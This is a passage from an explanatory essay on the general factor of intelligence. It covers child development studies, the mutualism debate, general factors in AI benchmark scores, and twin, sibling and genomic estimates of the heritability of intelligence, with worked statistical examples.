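|---|---|---|---|---|
| 425 | 4–17 | Two, a year apart | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| 268 | 4–11 | Two, a year apart | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| 313 | 6–11 | Three, a year apart | 0.81 (over two years) | 0.07 |
| 155 | 5–7 | 30 attention sessions, with broader tests at three of them | 0.77 to 0.81 | No comparable figure |

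Relative change is how much more or less a child improved than her age and starting level would suggest. *g* predicted the level children later reached, but it hardly predicted their relative change. Demetriou and colleagues conclude that *g* describes the level a child has reached and is not the factor that organises change.

This result is less surprising than it looks because the analysis adjusts for starting level. After adjusting for a child's first reasoning score, *g* can predict her change in reasoning only through the information her other scores add. The low correlations therefore don't mean that children with a high *g* stopped improving.

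The best evidence on change comes from the 313 children in Nicosia, Cyprus, because they took the tests three times. If children differ in a general rate of growth, those who gain more than expected in reasoning should also gain more than expected in memory. But relative changes in attention, working memory and two kinds of reasoning correlated with one another at only 0.03 on average in the first year and −0.04 in the second. Children who gained more than expected in an ability in the first year also did not tend to do so in the second, with correlations between −0.06 and 0 for each of the four abilities.

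Noise accounts for some of this. A change score depends partly on luck in two test sessions, so a lucky score in the middle session raises the first yearly change and lowers the second. Demetriou and colleagues report that in the group aged 4 to 17, change scores for working memory and spatial reasoning were very unreliable.

### What weak correlations between changes imply

Changes would correlate only weakly even if *g* were a common cause. Suppose that *g* accounts for half of the variance in each test, as in the ten-test example, that lasting specific skills account for 20%, and that luck accounts for 30%. Suppose too that children's levels of *g* correlate at 0.9 from one year to the next. The variance of the change in *g* is then 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2, and half of that, 0.1, reaches each test. Luck is different each time, so it adds 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 to the variance of each test's change.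 The correlation between the changes in two tests is:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6) ≈ 0.14

Scores on the two tests correlate at 0.5, but changes in those scores correlate at only 0.14. If each child's *g* stayed fixed relative to other children's, the changes would not correlate at all. The results from Nicosia therefore count against the idea that children differ greatly in how fast *g* grows, but they are compatible with a common cause that stays nearly constant.

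Mutualism predicts more specifically that a child who is strong in one ability will later gain more in another. Demetriou and colleagues tested 24 such links in the Nicosia data, and none was significant after they corrected for multiple tests. The best predictor of a child's next score in an ability was usually her last score in it. These results make strong links unlikely, at least over a year, but the study could easily have missed weak ones. With 313 children, an estimate of a single link could easily be off by 0.1. In the earlier example of mutualism with ten abilities, each link had a strength of only 0.075, yet together they produced correlations of 0.5.

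The wide age range in some samples also inflates the general factor. Seventeen-year-olds do better than four-year-olds on every test, so mixing them is enough to make scores on all the tests correlate positively. In the group aged 4 to 17, the average correlation between eight groups of tests fell from 0.54 to about 0.16 after adjustment for age and sex. A fall of that size would cut the first component's share of the variance from about 60% to 26%. IQ scores avoid the problem by comparing people of the same age.

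Demetriou and colleagues also used a statistical model to generate eight further rounds of scores for the two groups with only two real rounds. The model added 875 artificial children to one group and 532 to the other. By the tenth round, about 60% of the generated scores in the group aged 4 to 11 were outside the range of the real scores. The researchers accept that generated data are not independent evidence. The figures in the table above come from real children.

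### Training attention

The 155 younger children practised three attention tasks about once every two weeks. In one, they had to say which of two objects is bigger in real life when the picture showed it as smaller. Across children, performance on the three tasks correlated at 0.72. Within a child, scores on the tasks correlated at 0.46 across sessions, and this fell to 0.25 after Demetriou and colleagues removed the effects of steady improvement and other influences that could make scores rise together. So performance on the attention tasks was correlated within a child, but much less than across children.

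Theories in which attention limits many kinds of thinking suggest that improving attention should improve performance on other tests. Demetriou and colleagues looked for transfer from attention training to untrained abilities in 64 analyses and found no reliable effect. *g* predicted how broadly children's abilities changed during the training, with coefficients of about 0.35, but the link was weaker with the more reliable measures. *g* also did not predict how quickly children learned the attention tasks.

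The study had no untrained group, so it can't separate the effect of training from the effects of growing up or getting used to the tests. The children may also have learned how to do three particular tasks without gaining much control over attention in general. Demetriou and colleagues' theory is that different processes matter most at different ages. In the Nicosia data, it predicted the third round of scores no better than the assumption that each ability would continue as before.

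### The dispute over mutual reinforcement

Ren and colleagues (2026) reported more direct support for mutualism. They tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren three times on associative learning (the ability to link pieces of information) and fluid reasoning. Petrova (2026) reports in *Longitudinal study links associative learning gains to later improvements in fluid intelligence* that gains in each ability predicted later gains in the other.

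Four months after Petrova's article, Sorjonen, Melin and Melin (2026) challenged this conclusion in *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*. They had asked for the data and received no reply, so they simulated scores with the same correlations for the same number of children. This is a fair substitute because the effects in such models depend only on the correlations.

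Ren and colleagues' method separates a child's typical level in each ability from her ups and downs around it, then checks whether a child who is above her typical level in learning tends to be above her typical level in reasoning at the next test. Even with this method, Sorjonen and colleagues found clear support in only one direction. Learning predicted later reasoning with a coefficient of 0.29, but the coefficient from reasoning to later learning was 0.13, which chance could explain.

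They then tried four other models. Two ran the analysis backwards in time and pointed to harmful effects, as if children with higher initial scores in one ability lost ground in the other. A third estimated the effect of each ability on later change in the other and found none in either direction. The fourth assumed that the abilities had no effect on each other and that shared influences, some stable and some varying over time, made them rise and fall together. All five models fitted the correlations very well.

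### How a lagged correlation can mislead

A lagged correlation is the correlation between an earlier score on one ability and a later score on another. It can arise even when neither ability affects the other, though it looks like better evidence of causation than a correlation between same-day scores because causes come before their effects.

Take vocabulary and reasoning tests with the same mixture of *g*, specific skill and luck as before, and suppose that *g* never changes. Each test correlates with itself a year later at 0.7, because *g* and the lasting skill make up 70% of its variance. Vocabulary correlates with reasoning at 0.5, whether the two tests are on the same day or a year apart. Among children with the same first reasoning score, the standard formula gives the effect of vocabulary on later reasoning as:

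(0.5 − 0.7 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.5²) = 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.2

Vocabulary seems to improve reasoning in the example, even though it has no effect on it. If two children have the same reasoning score, the one with the better vocabulary probably has a higher *g* and was unlucky in the reasoning test. She is unlikely to be as unlucky next time, so her score will tend to rise.

Running the analysis backwards uses the same three correlations and also gives 0.2. Among children with the same *later* reasoning score, those with a better vocabulary started with higher reasoning scores, so they gained less or lost more. The same data therefore seem to show both that vocabulary helps reasoning and that vocabulary harms it.

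Ren and colleagues' method compares each child with her own typical level, which removes the effect of a constant *g* but not of temporary influences, such as an excellent teacher for one year. If these influences affect both abilities and last from one test to the next, the arithmetic above applies to a child's deviations from her typical level.

Sorjonen and colleagues argue that the sign of a genuine effect should reverse when the analysis runs backwards, but a genuine effect can keep its sign. Suppose that vocabulary does help, so that each child's later reasoning is 0.6 times her earlier reasoning plus 0.2 times her earlier vocabulary, plus luck. If the first scores correlate at 0.5, later reasoning will correlate with earlier reasoning at 0.7 (0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5) and with earlier vocabulary at 0.5 (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2). The backwards analysis, which predicts earlier reasoning from later reasoning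 and earlier vocabulary, then also gives vocabulary a coefficient of 0.2. Sorjonen and colleagues have shown that Ren and colleagues' data don't establish mutual reinforcement, but they have given little evidence against it.

An experiment could tell these cases apart. If a lottery decides which children get extra vocabulary lessons, the two groups will have about the same *g*, the same teachers and the same luck on average. If the lessons raised vocabulary by one SD, reasoning a year later would be 0.2 SD higher in the example with an effect and no higher in the example without one.

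Timing would also help distinguish mutualism from sampling. If vocabulary and reasoning tests draw on the same processes and the lessons strengthen those processes, both scores should rise at once. If vocabulary helps reasoning grow, the gain in reasoning should come later and build gradually.

Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 SD, researchers would need about 390 children per group. If the lessons raised vocabulary by only half an SD, the difference would be 0.1 SD, and researchers would need about 1,570 per group. The lessons would also have to improve vocabulary beyond the words on the test, because teaching only those words would raise scores without producing the broader gain that could improve reasoning.

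### General factors in AI models

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, to compare AI models. They can run a factor analysis by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes the analogy with human testing as mathematical rather than cognitive.

David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, the critic of mutualism, published an influential early analysis in 2024. Kearns (2025) recounts in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that they started with 3,862 language models from a public leaderboard and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates. All the benchmarks correlated strongly, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that Ilić and Gignac proposed calling the factor general achievement instead of intelligence.

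A later analysis of 156 models, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), also found a dominant factor. Another, *AGC-Bench* (2026), found one in tests of creativity, and that factor barely shrank after controlling for differences in fluid reasoning.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | 66% |
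| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 parts of one benchmark | 72% of what five factors explained |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | Six areas of creativity | 82% |
| Krakauer | 19 | Five benchmarks | 90% |

The methods differ, so the shares are only roughly comparable, but all exceed the usual 40% to 60% for people. One factor may still not be enough. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) attributes almost 70% of the variance to one factor but finds up to three factors larger than chance would produce.

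### Release date and size

Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, and this alone can produce a strong general factor. Suppose ten old models average 40% on every benchmark and ten new ones average 70%. Within each generation, scores on different benchmarks are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 5 points. Across all 20 models, the variance of each benchmark is 250, of which 15² = 225 comes from the gap between generations and 25 from differences within them. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 225 / 250 = 0.9. With five benchmarks, the first principal component accounts for 92% of the variance, even though a model that beats others of its generation on one benchmark is no more likely to beat them on another.

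Krakauer's five benchmarks cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. To check the effect of release date, he subtracted from each model's scores what a straight-line trend would predict for its date. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Release date explains part of the factor but probably not most of it. A straight line may miss some of the effect because progress can come in jumps. But the share was also 77% among seven models released between April and September 2024.

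Another possible explanation is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Kearns found that parameter count accounted for 47% of the variation in the dominant factor, and that adjusting for it reduced the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns concludes that the general factor is illusory and best explained as a stand-in for model size.

This goes too far, because correlations of 0.48 are still substantial and more than half of the variation in the factor had no link with size. Kearns also argues that three smaller factors replaced the dominant one in an analysis that included size. But that analysis also put the scores on a different scale, and using the new scale without including size produced almost the same three factors, so the change of scale seems to have broken up the dominant factor, rather than the allowance for size.

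Developers also usually train larger models on more text and with more computing power, and may use better methods. A factor analysis can't separate the effects of these influences from the effect of size if they all increase together, just as it can't separate two mental processes that every test requires.

### Shared training data and shared design

Krakauer suggests that the factor might also reflect shared training data or a shared mechanism. Language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and nearly all of them use a design called the transformer. Neither explanation is enough on its own, because something identical in every model can't make the models differ.

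Features that models share, such as training on internet text, can still determine how many subjects a difference between them affects. That text covers mathematics, law, programming and much else, so a model that learns more from it will improve in many subjects. If each company had trained its models on a single subject, more training would have produced specialists, and the general factor would have been weaker. A full explanation of the factor therefore needs both a quantity that varies between models, such as the amount of training, and a reason why that quantity affects so many tests.

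The analyses above use existing scores, so they can't establish what causes the factor. Kearns acknowledges this and suggests altering the circuits inside a model to see which abilities change. Developers could also run training experiments that psychologists can't run on people's brains. They could train two models that differ only in size, or add mathematical text to the training of one of two otherwise identical models and see whether it also gets better at programming or law.

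### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer argues that the general factor in AI rose and then fell. He used four of the benchmarks, leaving out advanced science, and analysed models from different periods separately:

| Release period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

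The last period began with reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering. Krakauer attributes the fall to companies beginning to specialise, after all following the same approach of larger models and more data.

The figure of 64% is too uncertain to support this. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models so that the four benchmarks had nothing in common, the first component still captured 64% or more of the variance about one time in 20. This would happen more often with only four models, and Krakauer accepts that this group is too small to test. The earlier fall from 92% to 80% comes from comparing eight models with seven, and it may partly reflect benchmarks that had become too easy. When most models score close to the maximum, the remaining differences are small and depend more on chance, which weakens correlations.

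Krakauer also reports that after he subtracted the general component from the five-benchmark scores, seven of the ten correlations were negative. He takes this as evidence that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. The component gives the five benchmarks nearly equal weight, so after its removal each model's five remaining scores add up to about zero, and a model that is above zero on one benchmark has to be below zero on others. This makes the average correlation about −0.25 even without any trade-off, and Krakauer's average was −0.24.

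### Inferring structure from *g* in people

The size of a general factor depends heavily on who is in the sample. The factor is larger in AI models than in people partly because the models differ widely in age and size. A sample that mixed small children with adults would also have a larger general factor than a sample of adults of the same age. So the larger factor in AI models doesn't show that they have a more unified kind of intelligence than people.

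People and AI models can also show a similar factor while working in very different ways. Haznitrama and colleagues gave both a test that involves searching boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes needlessly. The 11 people averaged 0.90 out of 1, and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves, so their main difficulty was remembering. The models always had the record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures. In one version, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when a written description accompanied the picture. Across the tests, eight of the ten models either showed no tendency to struggle where people struggled or tended to struggle where people did well.

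AI models also show that a common cause and many separate processes can coexist. Making a network larger can improve its performance on almost every test, as a common cause would. That improvement may consist of thousands of small gains in separate skills, as in Thomson's sampling model.

Researchers know of no single quantity that explains as much of the difference between people as size does between AI models. Brain size, for example, may account for only about 9% of the variance in IQ, while Kearns linked 47% of the general factor in AI models to model size. Psychologists therefore can't remove the effect of a known main cause, as Krakauer did with release date, and see how much of *g* is left.

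## How genes contribute to the spread

Geneticists can estimate how much of the spread among people is associated with differences in DNA, even without knowing what those differences do in the brain. For general intelligence, this share, called heritability, is estimated at about 0.6 to 0.8 in studies of twins and siblings and about 0.2 in studies that add up the effects of common DNA differences. The two kinds of study use different tests and count different kinds of genetic difference, and estimates from either can mistakenly include the effects of family background.

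### Twins and siblings

Identical twins have the same DNA, while fraternal twins share about half of the DNA differences that run in their family. If both kinds of twin grow up in equally similar surroundings, only genes can make identical twins more alike than fraternal ones. The gap between the two correlations then reflects half of the genetic variance, so doubling it gives the heritability:

heritability = 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins)

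Hsu (2014), in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, reproduces correlations in general cognitive ability from six groups of twins:

| Twins from | Identical | Fraternal | Heritability from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| United Kingdom | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Netherlands | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Minnesota | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
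| Colorado | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Australia | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

Most of these figures are below 0.6, probably because many of the twins were young. Twin studies show heritability rising from about 0.2 in infancy to about 0.6 in adulthood (Malawsky, Koko and colleagues, 2026, *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*).

The formula can err in both directions. If parents and teachers treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones, it overestimates the genetic contribution. If people tend to marry partners of similar intelligence, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genetic differences, and the formula underestimates it. Genes that matter only in combination can also make the estimate too high. Suppose that genes whose effects add up account for 50% of the variance, and pairs of genes that work only together account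 for another 20%. Identical twins share all of this, so they correlate at 0.70. Fraternal twins share half of the first part but only a quarter of the second, so they correlate at 0.30. The formula then gives 80%, although genes account for only 70% of the variance.

Other comparisons avoid some of these problems. Hsu lists a correlation in scores of 0.77 for 87 pairs of identical twins who grew up apart, and 0.05 for unrelated children who grew up in the same adoptive family. Researchers can also compare ordinary siblings, who share half of their DNA differences on average, though some pairs share 45% and others 55%. If genes matter, the pairs who share more should have more similar scores. Hsu warns that heritability can be much lower among people who grew up with poverty, malnutrition or little schooling, and such people rarely take part in twin and adoption studies.

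### Common variants

In a genome-wide association study, researchers test millions of places where people's DNA differs, one at a time, to see whether people with one version score higher than people with the other. Most of these studies cover common variants, which typically each shift a score by less than 0.1 SD, or 1.5 IQ points. Researchers can also estimate how much of the variance in scores all common variants account for together, including those with effects too weak to identify individually.

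*Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* (van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind on intelligence. It used UK Biobank's fluid intelligence test, which has 13 or 14 verbal and numerical questions. Because 38% of the participants had never taken the test, the researchers predicted their scores from 82 other variables. This raised the sample from 283,418 people to 455,402, and the number of separate common-variant signals from 390 to 550. The predictions were rough, correlating at only 0.46 with real scores that the researchers had hidden to test them. They also seem to have brought in some influences other than cognitive ability, such as social background.

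Van den Berg and colleagues found that common genetic variants accounted for 23% of the variance in scores from the first visit, and 22% when they averaged each person's tests. The figure fell to 16% when they added predicted scores, and they attribute the drop to the extra noise.

The test is also noisy. When people take it twice, their scores correlate at about 0.6, so about 40% of the variance comes from luck, mood and other things that change between sittings. Common variants can't account for that part. If they account for 0.22 of the total variance, they account for 0.22 / 0.6, or about 0.37, of the stable part. Twin studies often use longer and more reliable tests, so a good deal of the gap between 0.2 and 0.7 comes from differences in test reliability.

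### Whole genomes

Researchers long suspected that rare variants explained much of the rest of the gap, but they could not check this properly until they had read the complete DNA of several hundred thousand people. In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated heritability from about 40 million variants, including some with a frequency as low as 0.01%, in 347,630 unrelated UK Biobank participants. They also estimated it from 171,446 pairs of relatives in the same cohort, so any difference between the two estimates can't come from using a different test.

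For fluid intelligence, the variants accounted for 0.33 of the variance, compared with 0.41 in the estimate from relatives, a difference that could be due to chance. Dividing both figures by the test's reliability of about 0.6 gives roughly corrected estimates of 0.55 and 0.68. The corrected estimate from relatives is within the usual range for twins and siblings, and the one from DNA is close to it. Across 34 traits and diseases, the variants captured an average of 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives.

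*The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won*, an essay from November 2025, observes that both sides of the "missing heritability" debate considered the matter settled but disagreed about what the study had shown. Someone who trusts twin studies can point out that DNA now accounts for most of what relatives share. A sceptic can reply that 0.33 is about half the usual twin figure, and that even this may include effects of family background.

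Regional differences in people's backgrounds can be mistaken for genetic effects. If people from one region have slightly different DNA and also better schools, that DNA will be associated with higher scores even if it has no effect on the brain. Wainschtein and colleagues found that such patterns had substantially inflated their first estimates for fluid intelligence and education, and they corrected for people's birthplaces.

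Some genetic differences remain unmeasured. The main analysis left out variants with a frequency below 0.01%, and the sequencing method detects long rearrangements of DNA poorly. The reference genome also lacks about 8% of human DNA. Including the rarest variants changed the estimated heritability of most traits by only about 6%, but the method gave impossible negative values for many traits, so it may not be reliable for such variants. All these estimates come from people of European ancestry.

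### Comparing siblings

A variant can be linked to high scores even if a person's own copy has no effect on their score. A parent usually carries the variant too, and it may have led that parent to read to the child more. The variant may be more common in a prosperous region. Or people with different score-raising variants may tend to marry each other, so a child who has one of these variants is more likely to have others.

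Comparing siblings removes most of these effects. Each parent has two copies of every gene and passes on one at random. *Three Promising Directions in the Study of Intelligence With Genetic Methods* (Lee and Morris, 2025) compares the resulting differences between siblings to those between the treatment and control groups in a randomised experiment. If siblings with a certain variant reliably score higher than those without it, that variant or another near it on the DNA is a cause of the higher scores.

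Howe, Nivard and colleagues (2022), in *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects*, combined data on 178,076 siblings from 19 studies. They compared the number of copies of each genetic variant a person had with the average for that person's sibling group. If one sibling has two copies and the other has one, the average is 1.5, so one is 0.5 above it and the other 0.5 below. The effects of variants linked to cognitive ability were 22% smaller within families than in the population (confidence interval 6% to 37%). The effects were 10% smaller for variants linked to height and 47% smaller for those linked to years of education.

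When genetic effects shrink, heritability shrinks by a larger proportion, because variance depends on the square of an effect. If effects shrink to 78% of their size, the variance they produce shrinks to 0.78², or 61%. Howe and colleagues estimated that common variants accounted for 0.24 of the variance in cognitive ability in the population. Taking 61% of that gives about 0.15 within families, close to their estimate of 0.14.

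Other researchers have found both larger and smaller differences. Lee and Morris report that in research by Okbay and colleagues (2022), a genetic score, which adds up the estimated effects of many variants, had about 80% as large an effect on IQ within families as in the population. Lee and Morris also report that Tan and colleagues (2024) found little overall difference in heritability. In twins from England and Wales, the effect of a genetic score for intelligence was only 50% to 60% as large within families as in the population.

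A commercial genetic score has done better at predicting differences between siblings. In 4,642 pairs of UK Biobank siblings, its coefficient was 0.41 when family was ignored and 0.36 within families, or 88% as much. At the within-family rate, if one sibling's genetic score is 1 SD higher than the other's, a fairly typical gap, we would expect that sibling to score about 5 points higher on a test scaled like IQ. In many pairs, the sibling with the lower genetic score would do better on the test, because most of the variance between siblings has other sources. The company has not disclosed how it calculates the score, so outsiders can't check the result.

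Who takes part in a study may explain some of the disagreement. UK Biobank participants who took the fluid intelligence test were better educated than those who did not. People from poor backgrounds were therefore more likely to take it if they had genes that helped them at school, whereas people from favourable backgrounds needed such genes less. Among test takers, favourable genes would then go with less favourable backgrounds, which could hide the effect of background in population estimates. Van den Berg and colleagues found this pattern in people who took the test at their first visit, among whom direct genetic effects and effects linked to the parents' other genes correlated at −0.54. The correlation weakened to −0.28 when the researchers included people tested later, and was close to zero once they added the predicted scores.

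A direct genetic effect on IQ can work through traits outside the brain. In 1972, Christopher Jencks and colleagues objected that genes could affect IQ through a trait such as physical attractiveness, if adults give more attention to attractive children. Lee and Morris reply that the variants most strongly linked to IQ tend to be in parts of the genome that affect the development of nerve cells and the connections between them. This makes appearance an unlikely explanation for most of the effect, but it doesn't rule out genes that affect the brain and then raise scores by leading people to seek out different surroundings.

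### Testing the broken parts explanation

If people differ mainly because each carries different small defects, variants that damage genes should lower scores, and together they should account for much of the variance. The first prediction has held up well. Van den Berg and colleagues studied 438,285 people and found 26 genes in which very rare damaging variants affected fluid intelligence. Damage lowered scores in all 26, typically by 0.25 to 1 SD (about 4 to 15 IQ points), although the method could also have detected genes whose loss raises scores. Fourteen of the genes were already known to cause developmental disorders, but the results barely changed when the researchers left out people with a recorded diagnosis.

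The second prediction has done less well. Damage to a gene called *ANKRD12*, for example, lowers scores by about half an SD, but only 154 people in the sample carried it. Its share of the variance is the proportion of carriers times the square of the effect:

(154 / 438,285) × 0.5² ≈ 0.00009, or about 0.009%

Malawsky and colleagues cite an estimate that all rare variants in the protein-coding parts of genes together account for about 1% of the variance in adult cognitive performance. On the IQ scale, that is a variance of 2.25, or an SD of 1.5 points, well below the 4 points in the earlier worked example with 2,000 genes.

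One reason may be that selection removes the most damaging variants faster than the example assumed. Malawsky and colleagues estimated that, in genes under strong selection, inherited variants explained 3.5 times as much of the variance in children's IQ as new mutations did. If inherited and new variants do equal harm, the population has about 4.5 damaging variants for each new one, so each lasts about 4.5 generations. That implies each variant reduces fitness by roughly 22%, compared with 1% in the example. Malawsky and colleagues think they overestimated the share from new mutations, so the true reduction is probably smaller, but it would have to be much smaller to match the example.

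Protein-coding DNA makes up less than 3% of the genome, so rare variants elsewhere could add more. Wainschtein and colleagues found that variants with a frequency between 0.01% and 1% accounted for about 22% of the measured heritability of an average trait, and 43% for education. If the share for fluid intelligence is between these two, the variants account for 7% to 14% of its variance. If people differed only in these variants, their scores would have an SD of about 4 to 6 IQ points instead of 15.

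These shares suggest that selection has acted on the genes involved. *Is missing heritability actually missing?*, an essay on population genetics, points out that attributing missing heritability to rare variants implies strong selection on many of those genes. Rare variants are more numerous than common ones, but each accounts for less variance because fewer people carry it. Without selection, and in a population of constant size, these two effects cancel, and variants contribute evenly across the range of frequencies from 0 to 50%. Those below 1% would account for only about 2% of heritability, far less than the 43% for education. Population growth produces extra rare variants, but probably not enough to close that gap.

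But selection against a variant doesn't show that it lowers intelligence. A variant might raise test scores slightly and also cause heart defects. Some rare variants outside genes may therefore raise scores, so 4 to 6 points is closer to an upper limit than an estimate of how much these variants lower scores.

### Damage at different ages and levels of ability

Malawsky and colleagues also asked whether genetic damage matters equally for weak and strong performers, using IQ scores from 6,495 British children at ages 4, 8 and 16. Earlier studies of UK Biobank had linked rare damaging variants to lower scores, but researchers still have too little data to estimate each variant's effect accurately. The team therefore weighted each damaged gene by how strongly selection acts against damage to it, and added up the weights for each child. Children with higher totals had lower IQs, but the link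 weakened with age, mostly among low scorers.

At age 4, the link between this total and IQ was 3.9 times as strong near the bottom of the IQ distribution as near the top. By age 16, there was no clear difference. By contrast, genetic scores based on common variants, both for education and for its cognitive part, became more closely linked to IQ as the children grew, mostly in the upper half of the distribution.

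The simplest version of the broken parts explanation does not predict the pattern at age 4. If such defects produced most of the differences among people, they should separate strong performers from average ones about as much as they separate average performers from weak ones. The results suggest instead that serious damage to particular genes lowers some young children's scores, while something else increasingly distinguishes those who do best. The explanation fits better at age 16, when damage lowered scores by a similar amount throughout the distribution.

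Malawsky and colleagues suggest that some children with damaging variants have early health problems, such as heart defects or poor hearing, and catch up after treatment. The developing brain may also compensate for a single faulty gene. Both ideas are plausible, but the changes were small and came from one group of children, only 1,012 of whom took the test at age 4. The researchers used statistics to estimate many of the missing scores. They also warn against comparing the trends for rare and common variants too closely, because they calculated the two genetic measures differently.

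### Whether common variants are mild defects

Common variants account for more of the measured heritability than rare ones, so the broken parts explanation can be mostly right only if many common variants are also defects. Hsu thinks they are. He estimates that about 10,000 variants affect intelligence and that the less common version of each usually lowers it.

Hsu's evidence comes from comparing pairs of people. Suppose there are 10,000 such variants, each with a harmful version at a frequency of 10%, and count one copy of each per person. The average person then has 1,000 harmful versions, with an SD of 30. Someone who scores 3 SD below average has about 1,100, and someone who scores 3 SD above has about 900. Two people with 1,100 each will differ at about 1,960 places, because their harmful versions are mostly in different places, while two people with 900 each will differ at about 1,640.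 Hsu reports that low-scoring pairs did differ more than high-scoring pairs.

This is a clever test, but he had DNA from only several thousand people. His estimate of 10,000 variants depends on finding about 40 extra differences for each SD between two people's scores, and he calculated that noise could produce 50 to 100 such differences. A better test would use the hundreds of variants that researchers have since identified. If common variants are mostly mild defects, the newer version of each should lower scores much more often than it raises them.

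A variant that lowers scores isn't necessarily a defect. Natural selection would normally have kept a variant rare if it substantially reduced how many descendants its carriers had, so one that a tenth of people carry has probably done little harm to reproduction, or has had other benefits. One version of a gene might also make nerve cells produce slightly more of a protein than another version does, with the best amount depending on a person's other genes. In that case, neither version would be defective. Until researchers know what most common variants do inside cells, they can't say how much of the spread comes from defects and how much from differences of this kind.

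### Why heritability doesn't reveal a mechanism

Even a perfect estimate of heritability would leave this question open. The geneticist Richard Lewontin illustrated one reason in 1970. In his example, one handful of genetically varied seed grows in rich, uniform soil, and another handful from the same bag grows in poor, uniform soil. Within each plot, all the plants have the same surroundings, so genes account for every difference in height, and heritability is 1. But the difference in average height between the plots comes entirely from the soil.

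Suppose the plants average 100 cm in the rich soil and 60 cm in the poor soil, with an SD of 10 cm in each. The variance within each plot is 100, all of it genetic, so heritability is 1. Across both plots together, the difference in soil adds 20² = 400, so genes account for 100 out of 500 and heritability falls to 0.2, although the genes work exactly as before. Human height is highly heritable, yet according to Hsu, Europeans grew almost 2 SD taller as nutrition, hygiene and schooling improved.

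A problem with a genetic cause can also have a remedy that doesn't involve genes. People with phenylketonuria inherit two faulty copies of a gene for an enzyme that breaks down phenylalanine, a component of most proteins. On an ordinary diet, phenylalanine builds up and severely damages the developing brain. On a diet low in phenylalanine from soon after birth, most people with the condition develop normally or nearly so. Heritability measured in a population where everyone eats an ordinary diet would not show that changing the diet can prevent most of the harm.

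Heritability also tells us little about how genes work together. Most of the genetic variance in intelligence seems to be additive, meaning that it can be accounted for by adding up the average effects of individual gene variants. Hsu points out that relatives' scores are more alike roughly in proportion to the DNA they share, as we would expect if genetic effects added up. But genes that interact strongly can also produce additive variance.

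Suppose two genes make enzymes that work one after the other, and a fault in either enzyme stops the process and lowers IQ by 10 points. Having both faults also lowers IQ by 10 points, not 20, because either one is enough to stop the process, so the effects aren't additive. But if 1% of people have each fault, only one person in 10,000 has both, and about 99.5% of the variance is additive. If half the population had each fault, the additive share would be only two-thirds.

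Hsu therefore thinks that people can differ in a simple, additive way even though the brain has mechanisms whose parts depend on one another. This agrees with Tooby and Cosmides's view that everyone has the same complex machinery. It also means that additive variance is not evidence that the brain's design is simple.

### Hsu's extrapolation to 100 SD

Hsu nevertheless argues that if 10,000 variants affect intelligence and their effects add up, someone with the better version of every one would be about 100 standard deviations above average. He adds that some possible combinations of existing human genes would probably put a person as far beyond the mathematician John von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond an ordinary person.

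With N variants, each with a worse version at frequency p, the average person has N × p worse versions, and the SD is √(N × p × (1 − p)). Dividing the first by the second gives the distance from the average person to someone with none:

distance in SDs = √(N × p / (1 − p))

With N at 10,000, this distance is 100 SD only if p is 0.5. Hsu leaves out p to keep the calculation simple, but elsewhere he estimates it at 0.1 to 0.2, which gives 33 to 50 SD. These are also SDs of only the genetic part of intelligence. If heritability is 0.6, each equals √0.6, or about 0.77, of an SD in IQ, and the distance falls to between 26 and 39 SD, which would still be far beyond anyone who has ever lived.

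Hsu's best evidence that such distances are possible comes from breeding. After more than 100 generations of selection for oil content in maize, the highest and lowest strains differed by 32 times the original SD. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farm chickens lay almost one a day. These results show that existing variation can take a trait well outside its natural range, though new mutations can also contribute over so many generations. But breeders test each generation and discard what fails, which is much safer than predicting the result of thousands of changes at once. There are also physical limits. A hen needs about a day to form an egg, so she can't lay ten a day however many favourable variants she has.

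Debates in 2025 about editing many human genes at once raised statistical objections that apply here as well. The most serious is that researchers estimate the effects from people who are much alike. In the example with a frequency of 10%, nearly everyone has between 900 and 1,100 worse versions, so no data show what happens at 500 or at zero. Suppose x is a person's genetic distance from average in SDs, and compare two formulas for IQ:

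| x | 100 + 15x | 100 + 15x − 0.25x² |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 70 | 69 |
| 2 | 130 | 129 |
| 10 | 250 | 225 |
| 30 | 550 | 325 |
| 60 | 1,000 | 100 |

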